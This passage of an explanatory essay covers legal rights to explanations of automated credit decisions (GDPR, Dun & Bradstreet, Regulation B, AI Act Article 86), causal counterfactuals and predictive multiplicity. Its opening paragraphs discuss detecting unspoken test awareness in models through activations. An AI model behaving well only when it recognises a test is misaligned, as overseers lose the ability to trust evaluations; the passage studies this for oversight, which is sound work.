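Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used activation-reading tools to look for this kind of unspoken awareness in its models, usually with caveats about how far to trust the results. They treat their own tests as a substitute with known answers, and see the tools' failure there as a bad sign for harder cases. However, awareness of being tested might be easier to detect than the cause of the randomNum error, because it could appear in the activations as an idea absent from the prompt, like the secrets in the earlier tests.

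Even a reliable detection would show only that the model had represented the situation as a test. To find out whether its good behaviour depended on this, the developers would have to overwrite the relevant activations and rerun the model, and they would again face the problem of choosing what to replace them with.

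## Automated decisions about people: legal explanations and retrained models

A developer who doubts an explanation can often edit the input and rerun the model, but an applicant refused by a bank usually can't, because the bank controls the model. What she learns about the refusal therefore depends largely on what the law requires the bank to tell her. European and American law both give her a right to reasons, but neither clearly requires the bank to say what would have changed the outcome.

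### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included a right to an explanation of a particular decision.

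The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated credit assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. Even if the statement about equal weighting was true, it didn't show which facts would have changed the result, a weakness it shares with attribution scores.

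The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. It must let her understand which of her data the agency used, however complicated the system is.

The Court of Justice also says the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual is therefore one acceptable form of explanation, but the Court doesn't require it. The Court also doesn't specify which variations the agency would have to report, so the nearest counterfactual might be enough, even though it can leave out causes.

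The GDPR therefore requires an account of how the system used the person's data. That account might include a necessary condition or a sufficient reason, but it doesn't have to include either.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a stricter standard that would have required Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Anyone could then have worked out every counterfactual and checked any necessity claim about the score. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements as the minimum.

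A company can't avoid the duty by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority that received the model could test the altered inputs on it, which an applicant can't do herself, though the judgment doesn't require the authority to do so.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

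American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders typically list up to four reasons, such as card balances too high compared with credit limits.

The official commentary on the regulation accepts several ways of choosing these reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she is 25 points below that average on income and 20 points below on account history. If her total is 15 points under the pass mark, reaching the average on either factor would get her the loan. If it is 30 points under, she would have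 to reach the average on both. The lender can send the same notice in both cases, so the notice doesn't establish that either factor was a but-for condition of the refusal or sufficient for it.

Two other parts of the commentary come closer to causal claims. If a lender refuses an application because of a factor that triggers automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that factor, which is a sufficient reason for the refusal. If the lender uses both a scoring system and human judgement, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. This rule excludes some cases of preemption, because the lender can't cite a weakness that would have mattered only at a stage the application never reached.

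Maria's income and her recent default each led to automatic refusal. She would learn more from a notice that listed both than from one that listed only her income, but she wouldn't know from the list alone whether she had to correct both problems or only one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. She can ask about the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

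This right can cover decisions that are only partly automated, such as a loan officer's refusal of an application after reading a risk score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, points out in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the GDPR takes precedence where it requires an explanation.

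Article 86 also does not require a necessary condition or a sufficient reason. "The role of the AI system" could mean whether the officer would have approved the loan without the risk score, which would be a claim of necessity, but the bank could also describe the role by saying that the officer considered the score along with other documents. BEUC, a consumer group, argues that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should apply to Article 86 too, and that the explanation should be detailed enough to reveal possible breaches of the law. It has called for official guidelines to confirm this.

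Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies now, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended it, did not postpone Article 86. The amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will apply to systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

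A transitional rule makes early use of the right even more doubtful. If a high-risk system was already on the market before the classification rules took effect, the Act applies to organisations using it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exclude an unchanged credit model from Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

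### A counterfactual that clears the wrong feature

Even if the law required a counterfactual, a true one could mislead the applicant. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an "Old Boys' Club Bank" that checks the credit of male applicants and refuses everyone else outright. When Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan, the bank refuses her without checking it.

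If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her for failing the check. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her without looking at it. Neither her sex nor her credit is a but-for condition of the refusal, so a counterfactual notice could truthfully state that a male applicant with the same file would also have been refused. Most readers would take this to mean that the bank hadn't discriminated against her.

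This is a case of preemption, because Alice's gender led to the refusal and kept her bad credit from having any effect. Urbaniak and colleagues handle it with Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause, and call the fact that the test freezes a witness. Here the witness is that Alice did not fail a credit check:

| Change | Credit-check result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gender to male | Recalculated, so she fails | Refused |
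| Credit to good | Recalculated, but there is no check | Refused |
| Gender to male and credit to good | Recalculated, so she passes | Approved |
| Gender to male | Held fixed: she did not fail a check | Approved |
| Credit to good | Held fixed: she did not fail a check | Refused |

The fourth row identifies gender as a cause. No row identifies credit alone, and holding the check result fixed doesn't change that.

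The fourth row describes a man with bad credit who has not failed the check, which the bank's rules make impossible. Alice can therefore learn from it what led to her refusal, but not what would have got her the loan. For that, she needs the ordinary counterfactual in the third row. Someone who wants to complain about discrimination needs to know what led to the refusal, while someone deciding whether to apply elsewhere may care more about what would have got them the loan.

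The GDPR standard in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment would help Alice more than a single counterfactual would, because an honest account of the procedure would have to mention that the bank checks only men.

### When the credit check happens by chance

Urbaniak and colleagues also consider a bank that applies its policy inconsistently. It checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. Of those who fail the check, it approves 5% of the men and none of the women. Of those who pass, it approves all the men and 90% of the women.

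For someone with Alice's features, the probability of necessity is 0.045 for gender, because if she were a man, the bank would have to check her credit (90%) and then approve her despite it (5%). For credit it is 0.18, because if she were a woman with good credit, the bank would have to check it (20%) and then approve her (90%). The standard measure therefore ranks credit above gender, even though the bank probably never looked at her credit.

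Their alternative, probabilistic causal impact, averages over many versions of the witness test:

1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check this applicant as a woman and as a man.
2. Choose at random whether to change gender, credit or both, and whether to hold the credit-check result fixed.
3. Run the model with the actual features and again with the changed ones.
4. Count the draw towards each changed feature if the first run ends in a refusal and the second in an approval.

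Alice's gender then scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If the test never holds the check result fixed, credit scores higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.210 for gender.

The published scores don't quite follow the paper's default definition, because they double-count the chance of selecting each feature. Under that definition they would be 0.394 and 0.298, and the ranking would stay the same. However, the ranking depends on how often the check result is held fixed. The paper holds it fixed in half of the draws, but if it did so in fewer than about 16%, credit would again rank above gender. Anyone who reports such a score should therefore also report how often the test held each fact fixed.

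Part of the original problem also comes from ignoring what the bank knows. The 0.18 for credit depends entirely on the chance that the bank checked Alice. If its records show that it didn't, and we hold that fixed, the probability of necessity is 0 for credit and about 0.044 for gender. The ordinary measure then ranks the two correctly, but it still makes gender look almost irrelevant, so the witness test is needed to show how much gender mattered.

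### Equally accurate models that disagree

All these explanations apply only to the model the bank trained. But a bank could usually have trained a different, equally accurate model by starting from other random weights, using a slightly different sample of past customers or choosing different features. Predictive multiplicity occurs when such models make different predictions for the same person.

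Suppose a bank tests two simple models on 100 past customers. One approves anyone with a high income, and the other approves anyone with high savings:

| Customers | Number | Number who repaid | Income model | Savings model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high savings | 60 | 54 | Approve | Approve |
| High income, low savings | 10 | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, high savings | 10 | 5 | Refuse | Approve |
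| Low income, low savings | 20 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model is right about 82 customers, but they disagree about 20. A verifier could prove that the income model would refuse an applicant with a low income and high savings whatever else was in her file. Her refusal is unavoidable across those possible files, but it becomes avoidable if we also vary the model among equally accurate ones, because it depended on the bank choosing the income model.

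Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of this disagreement in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). Let f be the chosen model, S the set of competing models whose error is at most slightly higher, and n the number of people:

$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{g \in S} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq f(x_i)]$

$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{g \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq f(x_i)]$

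Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different output. Discrepancy is the largest share whose output would change if the institution switched to a single competing model.

On a well-known American dataset about reoffending, Marx and colleagues compared the most accurate model with competitors up to 1% less accurate. At least one competitor gave a different prediction for 44% of people (ambiguity), and a single competitor changed the predictions for over 17% (discrepancy). The models were simple linear ones, and the researchers searched specifically for competitors that disagreed. The figures therefore measure how many people's predictions could depend on the choice of model, not how many would change if someone simply retrained it.

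*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of retraining. It trains many models on random resamples of the same data and calculates how often two of them agree about each person. If 70 of 100 models would refuse Maria, two picked at random would agree on her case only about 58% of the time. A notice based on one of those 70 could still correctly state that no change to the rest of her file would have helped.

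Retraining also limits how long a counterfactual remains useful. "The model would have approved you with an income of 35,000" is a claim about the model that made the decision. If the bank has replaced that model by the time Maria earns 35,000, the claim is still true of the old model, but the new one may reject her application.

### Settling on one model

A bank can reasonably reply that it has to use some model. Human loan officers also disagree with each other, and an exam needs a pass mark even if a slightly different one would be just as defensible. With a single model, at least, two applicants with identical files get the same decision.

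In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong the person it affects. Their main concern is scale. If every lender uses the same model, its arbitrary choices can exclude the same people from credit everywhere, whereas different models would give them another chance.

This is a good defence of using a single model, but it doesn't support telling an applicant that her refusal had to happen, because the bank could have chosen a model that approved her.

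In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas propose that institutions choose among equally accurate models on other grounds, such as smaller differences between groups. In the example above, the bank could approve all 20 disputed customers and still be right about 82 of the 100. The bank might prefer not to, because an unpaid loan usually costs more than turning away someone who would have repaid, but it couldn't claim that accuracy required the refusals.

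Cooper and colleagues instead combine the votes of many models, which makes the result depend less on one training run. They make no automatic decision when the votes are too evenly split, and a person can then review the case. The review helps only if that person has information the models lacked. In the example, half of the disputed customers repaid, so an officer who knew only their income and savings would do no better than guessing.

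Another option is to decide close cases at random, so that the same applicants don't lose every time. This may be hard to defend to the people affected. In a survey by Meyer, Kim and colleagues, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2025), respondents strongly opposed randomising the outcomes. They also strongly opposed ignoring the disagreement and using a single model.
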